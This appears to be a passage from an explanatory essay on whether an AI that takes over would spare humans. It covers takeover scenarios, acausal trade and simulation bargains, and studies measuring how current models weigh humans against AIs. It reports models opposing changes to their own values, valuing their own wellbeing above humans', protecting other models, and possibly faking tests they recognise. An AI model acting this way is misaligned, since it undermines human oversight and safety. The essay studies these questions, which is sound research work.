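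Human history is less reassuring, because people often ask others what they want but don't always accept the answer. Governments in Canada and Australia took Indigenous children from their families, supposedly for the children's own good, and continued for decades although the parents objected.

Soares replied that he worried more about help people would go along with than help they would hate. Humans might approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, as the sixteen-year-old could. The debate did make him somewhat more open to the idea that a misaligned AI would keep existing people around and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 and hadn't decided how much higher to go. He remained much more sceptical that an AI would do right by people in a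 way they would recognise.

### Whether concern would survive reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate took place, thinks an AI of roughly human ability might well care about existing people, but he doubts that the concern would last once the AI had thought much harder about it. Similarly, someone from an ancient civilisation might be shocked that people today do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. People today don't feel callous about this, because they no longer believe such beings exist.

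Habryka suspects that a superintelligence could likewise come to regard "what existing humans want" as a confused idea. It might then direct its kindness at what it saw as a better version of that idea. He speculates that an AI that had learned from text might favour minds that were far better than humans at producing text. He thinks it more likely than not that he would himself end up giving no special consideration to beings just because they were already alive.

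Christiano treats this as a prediction about humans as much as about AI. If reflection removes concern for existing beings, humans who thought for long enough would be willing to replace the creatures around them with better ones. He doesn't believe they would give up 99% of their kindness this way, and he expects most people to find the idea implausible. Habryka replies that reflection needn't turn everyone into an impartial utilitarian. He argues that it could change the concept of kindness in thousands of ways, so a human and an AI that started with similar ideas of kindness could end up with very different ones.

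The comparison with spirits is weaker than it looks, because people stopped making offerings when they concluded that spirits didn't exist, while a superintelligence that studied humans would find that they exist and object to dying. It might decide that "wanting" is a crude description of what happens in a human brain and still care about what humans want, just as a vet who learns how pain works in a dog's nervous system may find the word "pain" crude and still want to relieve it.

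An AI could lose its concern without any such discovery. *Niceness is unnatural* imagines an AI that notices it is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. It could resolve the inconsistency by extending its niceness to people it can't see or by discarding the niceness altogether. The same essay describes someone who loves sneering at opponents but has a faint doubt about it, and stops after thinking it over. The weaker motive prevails there, so reflection could enlarge a small concern as well as erase it. An AI might also refuse any change that would remove its concern, as with Sekatskaya's "Psychopathy Pill".

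Experiments with current models provide only indirect evidence on this question. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) studied 54 runs in which language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Three values appeared in all the models and stayed very stable. Others, such as acknowledging uncertainty, were characteristic of only some models. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared models that had reached the same preferences by different routes. How easily the researchers could change a model's answers without retraining it depended largely on the preferences it had learned in the first stage. If concern for humans works the same way, developers would do well to instil it early.

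Reasoning can shift the values a model expresses too. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that models put more weight on pleasure and achievement, and slightly less on power, when they reasoned step by step before answering. But a model that rewrites its instructions or reasons before answering is doing much less than a superintelligence that redesigns its own mind.

### The narrow target

After this exchange, Yudkowsky and Soares published their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and developed the argument further on its website. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they warn that acting nicely 95% of the time doesn't make an AI 95% nice. A cashier might be honest on 19 shifts out of 20 because the camera works on those shifts. If the camera broke for good, she wouldn't limit herself to stealing 5% of the takings. Similarly, an AI's good behaviour today could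 come from motives that produce kind behaviour only in the situations it has met so far.

Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that an AI with some human values would give humanity a proportional share of what humans want. An AI that had every human value except a taste for novelty might work out the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this outcome, because engineers who could instil all the other values could almost certainly avoid leaving that one out. They use the example to show that one missing value can ruin the outcome even when the others are present.

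Even an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to change them first. People who love nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, or parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI could likewise want to remove human anger or stubbornness. If it had a tiny wish for people to be free but a slightly stronger wish for them to be calm, it could change them at the expense of their freedom.

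Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It could interpret this in many ways:

| What the AI tries to do | What could happen to people |
|---|---|
| Grant every wish | Everyone dies the first time somebody wishes for it |
| Separate people and grant each one's wishes | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives |
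| Satisfy all present desires, including cruel ones | People live with a great deal of spite and revenge |
| Keep to the values of the 2020s | People live under rules that suit them less and less |
| Treat nearly all life forms as people | Nematodes, the most numerous animals, get a paradise |
| Upload people and leave them alone | Whoever first masters the system rules the rest |

These are illustrations, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs won't have even this much concern. A superintelligence would presumably know which interpretation people had in mind but, like the AI that calculated pi, might not care.

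Most of these outcomes are terrible, but at least some people survive in four of them. The book's argument therefore does more to show that a slightly caring AI might give people a bad life than that it would kill them. Some of the disagreement about extinction is about whether a drastically changed or copied person has survived. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them into extremely different people without their informed consent, but not if they agree to become uploads. Soares thinks most people would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies and a computer later ran a copy of their brains.

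If an AI's concern for people included a willingness to listen to them, that would rule out most of the outcomes in the table, because people would object to those outcomes. Christiano thinks this willingness comes fairly naturally with wanting to help someone. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is one more detail that developers would have to get right.

### Evidence that could decide between them

Researchers could learn some of the relevant facts about minds before anyone builds a superintelligence. If AIs with very different designs and training all gave some weight to the interests of weaker beings, even when they gained nothing by it and thought nobody was watching, human kindness would look much less like an accident. If their kindness disappeared whenever training made it a disadvantage, Soares's view would look more plausible.

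The form of the concern matters as much as whether it exists. Researchers could offer an AI larger and larger rewards for harming a weaker party, and see whether it kept giving up the same share of its gains or harmed the party once the reward was large enough. They could also have the weaker party refuse the AI's help. On Christiano's view, a kind AI should then try something else. Researchers could repeat these tests after the AI had spent a long time examining and revising its values. If its concern for the same individuals survived many rounds of revision, Habryka's objection would be much weaker.

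Human survival might depend on whether an AI cares enough about people to give them even a trillionth of its resources. Researchers would struggle to distinguish that little concern from none, even in an honest AI, and an AI that recognised their tests could fake the results.

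## Treating the weaker as one hopes to be treated by the stronger

A superintelligence that cared nothing for humans might still be unsure whether it was the strongest being in existence. It could one day meet an older AI from another star, or build a successor more powerful than itself. It would then depend on the stronger being's attitude toward it, as humans had depended on its attitude toward them. Some people therefore hope that it would follow the rule of treating weaker beings as it would want stronger ones to treat it.

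### Good's rule and Van Belle's "recurprocity"

This is the *meta-golden rule*, credited to I. J. Good, a British statistician who predicted in the 1960s that intelligent machines would design still better ones. A later writer who credited Good remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but couldn't find it in print. It isn't in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where Good worries about unemployment and conflict between machines. It also isn't in *The Chief Entities* (1980), though that essay describes the kind of situation the rule is meant for.

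In *The Chief Entities*, Good imagines that far superior beings, perhaps machines, already govern the galaxy and keep humans in something like a zoo. He tells readers not to complain, "since it is better to live on a preserve than in a jungle". He expects these beings to reveal themselves soon after humans build a machine cleverer than people, in case humans become unruly. If he were right, an AI that took over Earth might meet its superiors almost at once. Good thinks fear of retaliation will probably shape humanity's dealings with other worlds more than ethics will, at least until humans mature.

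Van Belle calls a similar idea *recurprocity*, a blend of "recursive" and "reciprocity". An AI that treats humans well can hope that its successor will treat it well, and the successor can reason the same way about the AI that comes after it. Recurprocity is one of eight principles that Van Belle thinks a sentient superintelligence might hold:

| Principle | What it would mean | Van Belle's confidence |
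|---|---|---|
| Recurprocity | The AI treats weaker beings as it hopes stronger ones will treat it | High |
| Increasing morality | The more sentient the AI is, the kinder and fairer it is | Low |
| Moral acuity | It draws finer moral distinctions, for example between individual humans | High |
| Moral diversity | The best AIs are better than any human and the worst are worse | High |
| Insurance | It preserves other species in case they have qualities it can't replace | High |
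| Precaution | It protects beings that might be sentient | High |
| Bloodline | It favours its parents and offspring | Low |
| Gradualism | It gives less to species that are less sentient | High |

Van Belle describes these ratings as subjective and tentative, and says that no empirical evidence supports the principles. The two low ratings are unfavorable for humans, who would benefit from an AI that grew kinder as it developed or felt it owed something to its makers. Gradualism is also hard to reconcile with recurprocity, because an AI that puts its own needs ahead of humans' can follow both principles only if it accepts coming second to its own successor.

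A superintelligence could follow the meta-golden rule because it thought the rule was right, because it feared that something stronger might be watching, or because it was keeping its side of a bargain with beings it could never contact. These reasons would protect humans to different degrees.

### The rule as a moral principle

Applying the golden rule to people of lower rank is an old idea. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* notes that Jesus extended it to lepers, the poor and other outcasts. To apply the meta-golden rule, a superintelligence would imagine a being as far above it as it is above humans, ask how it would want that being to treat it, and treat humans that way.

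This rule can fail because an AI might want odd things from its superiors. One that calculates pi would want more computers, which are no use to a town that needs drinking water. We can avoid this by describing its wish more generally, as a wish to be left the means to pursue its own aims. Humans would then get the means to pursue theirs. But this AI might not mind if its superior deleted it and calculated pi faster, so it could think it fair to replace humans with beings who were better at friendship and music.

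An AI could also understand the rule perfectly and give it no weight, like the ethics expert that took the town's river. In *Epistle to the Successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) asks future AIs to be kind to life on Earth and hopes to start a discussion about which arguments would make sense to minds with radically different values. If moral arguments don't move an AI, such a letter would have to appeal to its self-interest. According to *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, following the golden rule can even be irrational under *causal decision theory*, in which an agent should choose whatever it expects to cause the best outcome. An AI that reasons this way would need to expect some benefit from being kind in order to choose kindness.

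### Kindness as insurance

The benefit might come from a stronger being that rewards mercy. Let *p* be the chance that such a judge exists, finds out what the AI did and rewards it for sparing humans. Let *B* be the reward and *c* the cost of sparing them, both as shares of everything the AI could otherwise have. If the AI cares only about its expected resources, it spares humans when

*pB* > *c*.

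Ryan Greenblatt estimates that *c* is under a billionth if the AI is patient and has already won. If the judge would increase the AI's resources by 1%, a one-in-ten-million chance of that reward is enough to justify giving up a billionth of its resources. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* similarly argues that even a very remote possibility of being tested justifies using a billionth of the universe for kindness to humans.

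The calculation looks much less favourable once the AI considers judges with other values. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares asks why a judge wouldn't reward an AI for being very good at achieving its own goals, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. A judge who admired efficiency might penalise the AI for wasting a month on humans. If *q* is the chance of such a judge, and the penalty is as large as the reward, the AI spares humans only when (*p* − *q*)*B* > *c*. With a reward of 1% and a cost of one billionth, the results are:

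| Chance of a judge who rewards mercy | Chance of a judge who penalises it | Net gain from sparing humans, in billionths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | None | +9 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | −1 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | −11 |

Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God in case he exists, has the same weakness, because there might be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. But judges who reward mercy and judges who reward something else needn't cancel out. Any species that builds an AI has an obvious motive to want mercy rewarded, while hardly anyone has a motive to reward an arbitrary goal such as making corkscrews. However, only powerful judges matter, and some of them might be AIs that killed their own makers and might not want mercy rewarded.

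Bostrom argues in *AI creation and the cosmic host* that human civilisation most likely exists within a "cosmic host", whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. Its members might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods or the operators of a simulation. He suggests humility toward them. But a humble AI that wanted to please the host would still have to guess whether the host cared about humans.

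A successor is a more predictable judge, because the AI would build it. But that also means the AI could protect itself more directly than by being kind to humans, by giving its successor goals it likes. Recurprocity matters mainly if the AI can't control those goals, and the successor then needs its own reason to follow the precedent, such as fear of the next AI. A generation that knew it was the last would have no such fear, and so no such reason to be kind. The generation before it could foresee this and would have no such reason either, and so on back to the first. This motive for kindness therefore lasts only while every generation thinks that something stronger may still come.

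### Bargains with beings one can never contact

A judge who might arrive someday can at least inspect what the AI did. In *acausal trade*, nobody ever arrives. Suppose two AIs live so far apart that no signal can pass between them. Clipper wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are. Guardian wants people everywhere to survive. They could trade as follows:

1. Clipper works out that AIs like Guardian probably exist and what they want, and Guardian works out the same about Clipper.
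2. Guardian decides to make paperclips in its own region if it predicts that Clipper will spare the humans in Clipper's region, and otherwise to make none.
3. Clipper predicts this decision.
4. Clipper spares its humans if the paperclips it expects from Guardian outnumber those it gives up.

An agent that follows causal decision theory would refuse, because nothing Clipper does can cause a paperclip to appear in Guardian's region. The dispute goes back to a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A predictor offers you two boxes, and you can take both or only the second. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. A causal decision theorist takes both, since the choice can't change what is already in the boxes. But if the predictor is right with probability *a*, people who take only the second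 box can expect $1,000,000*a* on average, while people who take both can expect $1,000,000(1 − *a*) + $1,000. Taking only the second box has the higher average payoff when *a* is above 50.05%.

Soares favours taking one box in that case, and works on *logical decision theory*, a family of theories that recommend it. Agents who follow such a theory could in principle trade with Guardian. But they are no nicer than other agents. If the predictor fills the box whatever they do, they take both boxes. If they play against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, they cheat it, because the rock's behaviour doesn't depend on theirs.

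According to *Acausal normalcy*, agents trying to predict each other's predictions can avoid an endless regress by writing arguments or proofs about each other instead of running full simulations. Scott Alexander's story *[REPOST] The Demiurge’s Older Brother* (2017) imagines a negotiation between such agents, in which a young superintelligence discusses terms of surrender with its own model of an older one. When the young superintelligence threatens the model with superweapons and says the model probably can't feel anything, the model replies that it is scared.

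In the trade between Clipper and Guardian, Guardian gives Clipper something in return for human survival. Humans offer nothing themselves, and their survival depends on whether someone like Guardian exists, can predict Clipper well enough, and is willing to make the trade.

### An AI that cannot rule out a test

The rewards could also come from humans, in a future where they kept control of AI. They could run simulations of AIs that had just taken over, and reward those that spared the simulated humans by making some of what those AIs wanted in the real world. An AI that had really taken over would not know whether it was in one of these simulations, so it might spare people just in case. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted on an online forum in 2007. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* mentions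 it briefly as "anthropic capture".

Suppose humans keep control in a fraction *s* of possible futures and spend a share *r* of their resources on these rewards. In the other futures, sparing humans costs the AI a share *c*. A policy of mercy then gives the AI more of what it wants on average if

*sr* > (1 − *s*)*c*.

If *c* is a billionth and humans keep control in half of all futures, the reward needs to be only slightly more than a billionth of their resources. If they keep control in a tenth of futures, it needs to be nine billionths. At one future in a million, it rises to a thousandth, and at one in a billion, humans couldn't offer enough. The number of simulations doesn't change these amounts, provided that humans divide the same total reward among them.

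### Soares's objections

Soares thinks that people who hope for such bargains overestimate what humans have to offer. A developer might have an AI locked in a box. It promises her half the universe if she lets it out. She can't read its mind, but she puts the chance that it is honest at 50%. That gives her a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than whatever a rival's AI would leave her, so she opens the box. A dishonest AI would look the same to her, and once out it would keep the whole universe instead of half. Like the rock that always cooperates, she would release either one, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its promise.

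To change this, she would have to release the AI only if it really would pay. Soares thinks that anyone who understood an AI's mind that well could probably build a friendly one and wouldn't need the bargain. He expects a superintelligence to manipulate her long before she understood it that well, or her company to release it because competitors are close behind.

Soares thinks asking for less doesn't help much. A single star system is such a tiny part of the reachable universe that even a minuscule chance that she could tell honest AIs from dishonest ones might seem to justify giving her one. But he argues that about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence, or odds of roughly 4 × 10²² to one, would be enough to rule that chance out. A superintelligence could probably get that much by studying her brain and seeing that she never looked in the right place.

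Distant benefactors could trade with the AI on humanity's behalf, but Soares expects them to find better uses for their resources. They would have to give it paperclips in exchange, and they could support flourishing civilisations with fewer resources where friendly AIs already exist. Helping humans would also compete with everything else that distant beings might want, such as giant gold obelisks.

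This objection is stronger than it may seem. Sparing humans might take only a billionth of the resources an AI could reach, but that could still be a galaxy or more. With the same resources, a benefactor who wanted many happy people could create far more than eight billion of them at home. Only a benefactor who cared about people who already exist would have a reason to rescue the ones on Earth.

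Soares grants that an AI might scan human brains before killing everyone, in case it later met aliens who would buy the scans. The aliens might then give the scanned people somewhere to live. He thinks this hope depends on the aliens being kind and doesn't require any special decision theory.

Soares also doubts that simulations would fool a superintelligence. The real world contains vastly more computing power than any simulation humans could run, and an AI could check whether it was in a simulation by trying to solve problems that need a great deal of computing power, such as factoring certain huge numbers. A promise to make simulated AIs suffer for killing people would be a threat, and he expects an AI to ignore threats because giving in would invite more.

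### Matolcsi's reply and the responses

Matolcsi proposes leaving the simulations to humans' descendants, who would have a friendly superintelligence and the resources of many galaxies. Soares's tests work best against simulations that present-day developers could build. They would help an AI that had only just taken over less, because a much older superintelligence trying to imitate a real universe would know at least as much as that AI about what real universes look like.

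Matolcsi also says he isn't trying to trick or threaten the AI. If humans really do reward it in the futures where they keep control, an AI that spares them gains on average, so the arrangement amounts to acausal trade. The simulations are meant to influence AIs that wouldn't make such a trade on theoretical grounds but would notice that they were probably being simulated. He accepts that other beings could make similar offers, so an AI would be unwise to give everything to humans.

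Soares considered a case in which humans received half the universe and later gave 1% of the universe back to the AI. The AI would refuse, because it would end up with 51% instead of 100%. This objection doesn't apply to Matolcsi's plan, because what the AI receives comes from futures in which it lost and would otherwise have had nothing.

One respondent pointed out that the plan depends on *s*, the fraction of cases in which humans succeed in aligning AI. If failure was almost inevitable, people would need the plan most, but hardly any successful futures would exist to provide the resources for all the others, and humans would again need charity from aliens. The respondent also wondered whether the successful humans should give up any resources at all, since they could recreate Earth in their own universe. Nobody alive today can make the trade, because people can't yet predict a superintelligence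 well enough to reward only the merciful ones, so they can only hope that their descendants will want to do it.

Another difficulty is that the AI has to guess what the testers want. They might want it to spare humans, or all animals, or to bring back the species that humans wiped out. Matolcsi's version reduces the problem, because an AI that has just defeated humans can easily guess what surviving humans would have wanted. The AI knows very little about the testers in *Karma Tests*, so it has less reason to think that they favour humans in particular. Greenblatt thinks trades of this kind are one reason an AI might let people live, but that it would be insane to depend on them.

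### From a preserve to equal standing

The moral version could secure the most for humans. An AI that wanted its own superiors to treat it as an equal would have to treat humans as equals. One that wanted only kindness and some room to pursue its projects would owe humans only that, and could still rank them below itself.

An AI that was merely insuring itself, or keeping its side of an acausal trade, would look for the treatment of humans that used the fewest resources and still satisfied the judge or trading partner. That might be a comfortable reserve on Earth, like Good's galactic zoo, or brain scans in storage. If the AI was rewarded only for keeping humans alive, they could live without any say in how it governed them. They might get a small share of resources that was still enormous by today's standards, but only if someone was willing to reward the AI for giving it to them.

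Even this protection would probably come too late for many people. An AI would give up only a billionth of its resources by sparing people if it had already won. If sparing them during the takeover lowered its chance of success by one percentage point, it would expect to lose about 1% of the value of winning. The AI would then have to be certain that a judge offering a 1% reward exists just to break even.

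## What present AI models show about their regard for humans

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but researchers have asked today's language models whose life they would save, whose judgement they would trust and how they would divide goods. The answers give some idea of which attitudes current training produces, but they go out of date quickly. Many of the best-known experiments used models from 2024 or 2025, and their results describe only those models unless someone has repeated the experiments on newer ones.

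### How forced choices become exchange rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured what 23 AI models value by making them choose between pairs of outcomes. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

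They then turned the choices into numbers. If *P* is the fraction of trials in which a model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y*, their formula is

*P* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average value to the model, σ is how much that value varies from one answer to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model that picks *x* half the time values the two equally. If it picks *x* 84% of the time, the gap between them is as large as the typical variation in that gap.

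To compare lives, the researchers varied how many people were at stake and fitted a curve for each group,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of people. Two numbers of people are worth the same to the model if their curves reach the same height. When two groups have the same *a*, one life in the first is worth e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*) lives in the second, so a gap of 2.3*a* between the *b*s gives an exchange rate of ten to one.

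OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, valued Japanese lives above American lives at roughly this rate. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain humans. If such rates were reliable, they would come close to measuring *w*, the weight an AI gives to human welfare.

The choices followed a pattern. The largest models' choices were circular, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, less than 1% of the time. When these models answered open-ended questions, they named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Larger models' choices favored gaining power by force less than smaller models' did, but they also opposed future changes to the models' own values more.

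### Why the rates are hard to interpret

The ten-to-one rate comes from the fitted curves, not from anything GPT-4o said. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model might deny favouring any country if asked outright. The rate also depends on the shape of the curves. On a logarithmic curve, going from one life saved to ten adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 10,000, which hardly anyone would defend as a moral view. If *a* differs between two groups, the rate also changes with the number of people involved, so no single figure describes it.

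Another problem is that the question presented the options as observations and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. News that doctors have saved 100 people from a disease could imply that the disease is spreading, so a model might choose the other option without caring any less about those people.

The models also had to answer immediately, with a single letter. In a comment quoted in *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, an online discussion of such experiments, Mazeika said that the rates moved much closer to 1 when models could reason in writing before they answered. The original rates may therefore be more like a snap reaction than a considered view. A superintelligence deciding what to do with humanity could presumably reason first.

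### What the 2026 retests found

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment on five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.6. They let the models reason briefly before answering, and asked the same questions either on their own or as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Rankings within the categories of human life and self-preservation were among the less stable.

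Claude Sonnet 4.6's priorities varied with the setting in which it was tested. The researchers asked about preventing a death in each of seven world regions, and about preventing AI self-modification. When the model was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing self-modification above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings. Someone who tested it in only one setting could have concluded either that it put an AI's concerns above human lives or that it never did.

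In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) used five methods to question the same eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, about the same 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI, such as being shut down or losing its memory between conversations. In one method, the model chose between two outcomes. In another, it could collect points on steadily worse terms until it decided to stop, and in a third it was asked directly for an exchange rate. Only 12.4% of the variation that set one model's preferences apart from another's stayed the same across the methods. The rest depended on the combination of model, method and outcome. Hung estimates that a reliable profile of a model's preferences would take about 38 methods. These figures exclude three of the models, including Claude, because they gave too few usable answers.

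This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) also tested eight models on trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion and human oversight. According to Hung, they found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of model-topic combinations, and none at all in 54.2%. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, had found that larger models had more coherent preferences.

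Even consistent preferences may have little effect on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced choices and found that models almost always placed a higher value on saving more members of a group than on saving fewer, but it reports a gap between those values and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites similar work, in which different models described their values in nearly identical terms but often did not act in line with them.

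The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a method like Mazeika's to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The models choose, for example, which of two people, companies or countries they would rather see gain influence. They don't have to weigh their own welfare against anyone else's, so the results can't confirm or overturn the finding about GPT-4o.

### A chimpanzee more capable than a human

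An AI might value humans highly for a reason, such as their cognitive capacity, that would later count against them. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven models dilemmas in which two individuals were dying of a disease and there was enough medicine for only one. Each individual was a human or a chimpanzee with either high or low cognitive capacity, and all could suffer equally. The models answered each dilemma 50 times, and the researchers compared their answers with those of 296 Americans from an earlier study.

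| Who needs the medicine | Americans favoured | Models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Human and equally capable chimpanzee | The human | Neither (all seven) |
| Human and more capable chimpanzee | The human | The chimpanzee (five), neither (two) |
| Human and less capable chimpanzee | The human | The human (six), neither (one) |
| Two humans, one more capable | The more capable one, weakly | The more capable one, strongly (nearly all) |

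The same models also had to choose which of two sinking boats to rescue. They nearly always saved one human over dogs or pigs, even when the other boat held 100 animals. Their preference for humans was much stronger than that of adults or children.

In the boat dilemmas, the models may have favoured humans for being human or for being more capable than dogs. A superintelligence that kept the first preference would put people first however clever it became. If it instead ranked by capacity and applied that rule to itself, it might save one AI over 100 humans. The models' answers to the medicine dilemmas suggest that they rank by capacity. People's bias toward their own species looks like prejudice when it harms a chimpanzee, but in a superintelligence it would protect humans better than ranking by capacity. A model could learn to rank by capacity whether or not doing so is justified.

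Jotautaitė and colleagues call this interpretation tentative. The dilemmas drew attention to cognitive capacity, and a model might have favoured whichever individual scored higher on any trait mentioned, even one that plainly doesn't matter morally. The researchers suggest testing this with traits such as cuteness. The questions came from published psychology studies that the models had probably seen in training, and some models may have noticed they were being tested. None of the dilemmas included an AI. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might answer differently.

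Another part of the study suggests that models pick up human conventions about who matters. The researchers collected 1,003 remarks that treated animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, models recognised 86% of them as speciesist but judged only 34% to be morally wrong. The models refused 95% of the time to continue a sentence about killing or eating a cat, dog or dolphin, but usually complied when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken. An AI that learned its ethics this way might treat humans well for as long as it learned from writing in which humans matter.

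### Whether AIs prefer other AIs

In 2025 Laurito and colleagues reported what they called AI–AI bias. They took 109 products, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film plots, each with one description by a person and others by five language models. The same five models then chose between a human description and an AI one. All five chose AI-written product descriptions more often than human judges did. When GPT-4 had written the AI description, the models chose it 77% to 95% of the time and the human judges chose it 36% of the time.

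This could mean that models favour their own kind, or just that they prefer a certain style of writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to see whether each model had a special preference for its own text. On average, a model chose its own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, given how popular the text was and how much the model preferred AI writing overall. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a preference of five points, but it could have missed one of two or three. Laurito's main finding stands, but it looks like a shared taste in prose. That taste could still hurt people who have to sell things to AI buyers, even if the buyers aren't biased against humans.

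Models can instead favor writing that they are told is human. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) reports experiments from spring 2025 in which 13 models compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with imitations by GPT-4. Without labels, the models chose the imitation about half the time. They chose it 30% of the time when a label said that an AI had written it, and 64% when the label credited a human. This 34-point gap was two and a half times the gap among 556 human readers. Haverals and Martin suspect that the models had learned people's prejudice against machine-made art.

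In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms with various tasks. All eight gave the humans higher ratings on average. The models then saw ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, and were asked to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better predictor in half the trials, but the models bet on it more often than that, in about 70% of trials when the task was to predict students' performance.

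Those results are from mid-2024. When Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, the models were much better at spotting the stronger predictor. Their remaining preference for algorithms was small and statistically borderline, and they no longer gave humans clearly higher trust ratings. If anything, algorithms now did slightly better in the ratings than in the bets, the reverse of the 2024 pattern.

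Models may also give in more easily to other AIs. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (September 2026), Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani asked 12 open-weight models questions after showing them seven identical wrong answers from other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabelled, 17.4% when they were labelled as AIs, and 11.8% when they were labelled as humans. The last figure is too close to 13.3% to count as a difference, so the models deferred more to AIs than to unlabelled participants but did not clearly defer less to humans.

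Meaningless labels had an even larger effect. Models assigned to "Group Blue" adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from Blue and only 4.2% when it came from "Group Green". This suggests a general habit of siding with one's own group, which models could have learned from people, more than a special loyalty to AIs. Soffer and colleagues suggest that humans may escape the penalty because developers train models to defer to humans. Alternatively, the models may have taken the unlabelled participants for humans, which would explain why adding the label made so little difference. When the models reasoned before answering, they adopted the wrong answer half as often, and group labels had little effect.

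Models' apparent favouritism towards AI is sometimes about AI as an industry. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that giving a job an AI-related title raised the salary that 11 models predicted for it by about 10%, with all other details the same. A model can be too enthusiastic about careers in AI without thinking that AIs matter more than people. Researchers also found in 2026 that models sometimes act to protect other models.

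### The same values for humans and AIs

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 3,000 dilemmas in which two values conflict. In one, an AI finds that another AI has faked some of its medical results, but reporting this would halt trials that are helping dying patients. If a model chooses to report the fraud, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. The researchers used many such choices to rank 16 values for each model, much as chess ratings rank players by their wins and losses.

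For each of ten models, they then ranked values concerning humans and values concerning AIs separately. On average, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when it concerned humans, and privacy 5.9 places higher. Communication ranked 6.3 places higher when it concerned AIs. The two rankings were more alike in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.85 between capability and similarity.

The rankings don't show whether cleverer models care about humans and AIs equally. A man might put honesty before privacy with both friends and strangers, and still save a friend before a stranger every time. A model could likewise have identical rankings for humans and AIs and always put AIs first. The result is compatible with both equal concern and condescension toward humans. The correlation also comes from only ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the dilemmas and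 decided which values they involved.

### How models divide things

A superintelligence with most of the world's resources would be in the position of the "dictator" in an economists' game, who receives some money and decides alone how much to share. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) had several models play this game with different instructions, because small changes in wording can significantly change what a model decides. The game is less informative with a model than with a person, because a model usually can't use the money it keeps and so may give up nothing by sharing.

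Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* that AI agents dividing points favoured their own group over another group of agents, but not over a group they were told was human.

Other studies have models judge how to divide things among people. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), both models and people thought a division fairest when it was *envy-free*, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's share. Most models were less willing than people to call other divisions fair. An envy-free division between humans and AIs could still be very unequal. If humans got the farmland and AIs got every other planet, perhaps neither would want to swap, because humans need the farmland to grow food.

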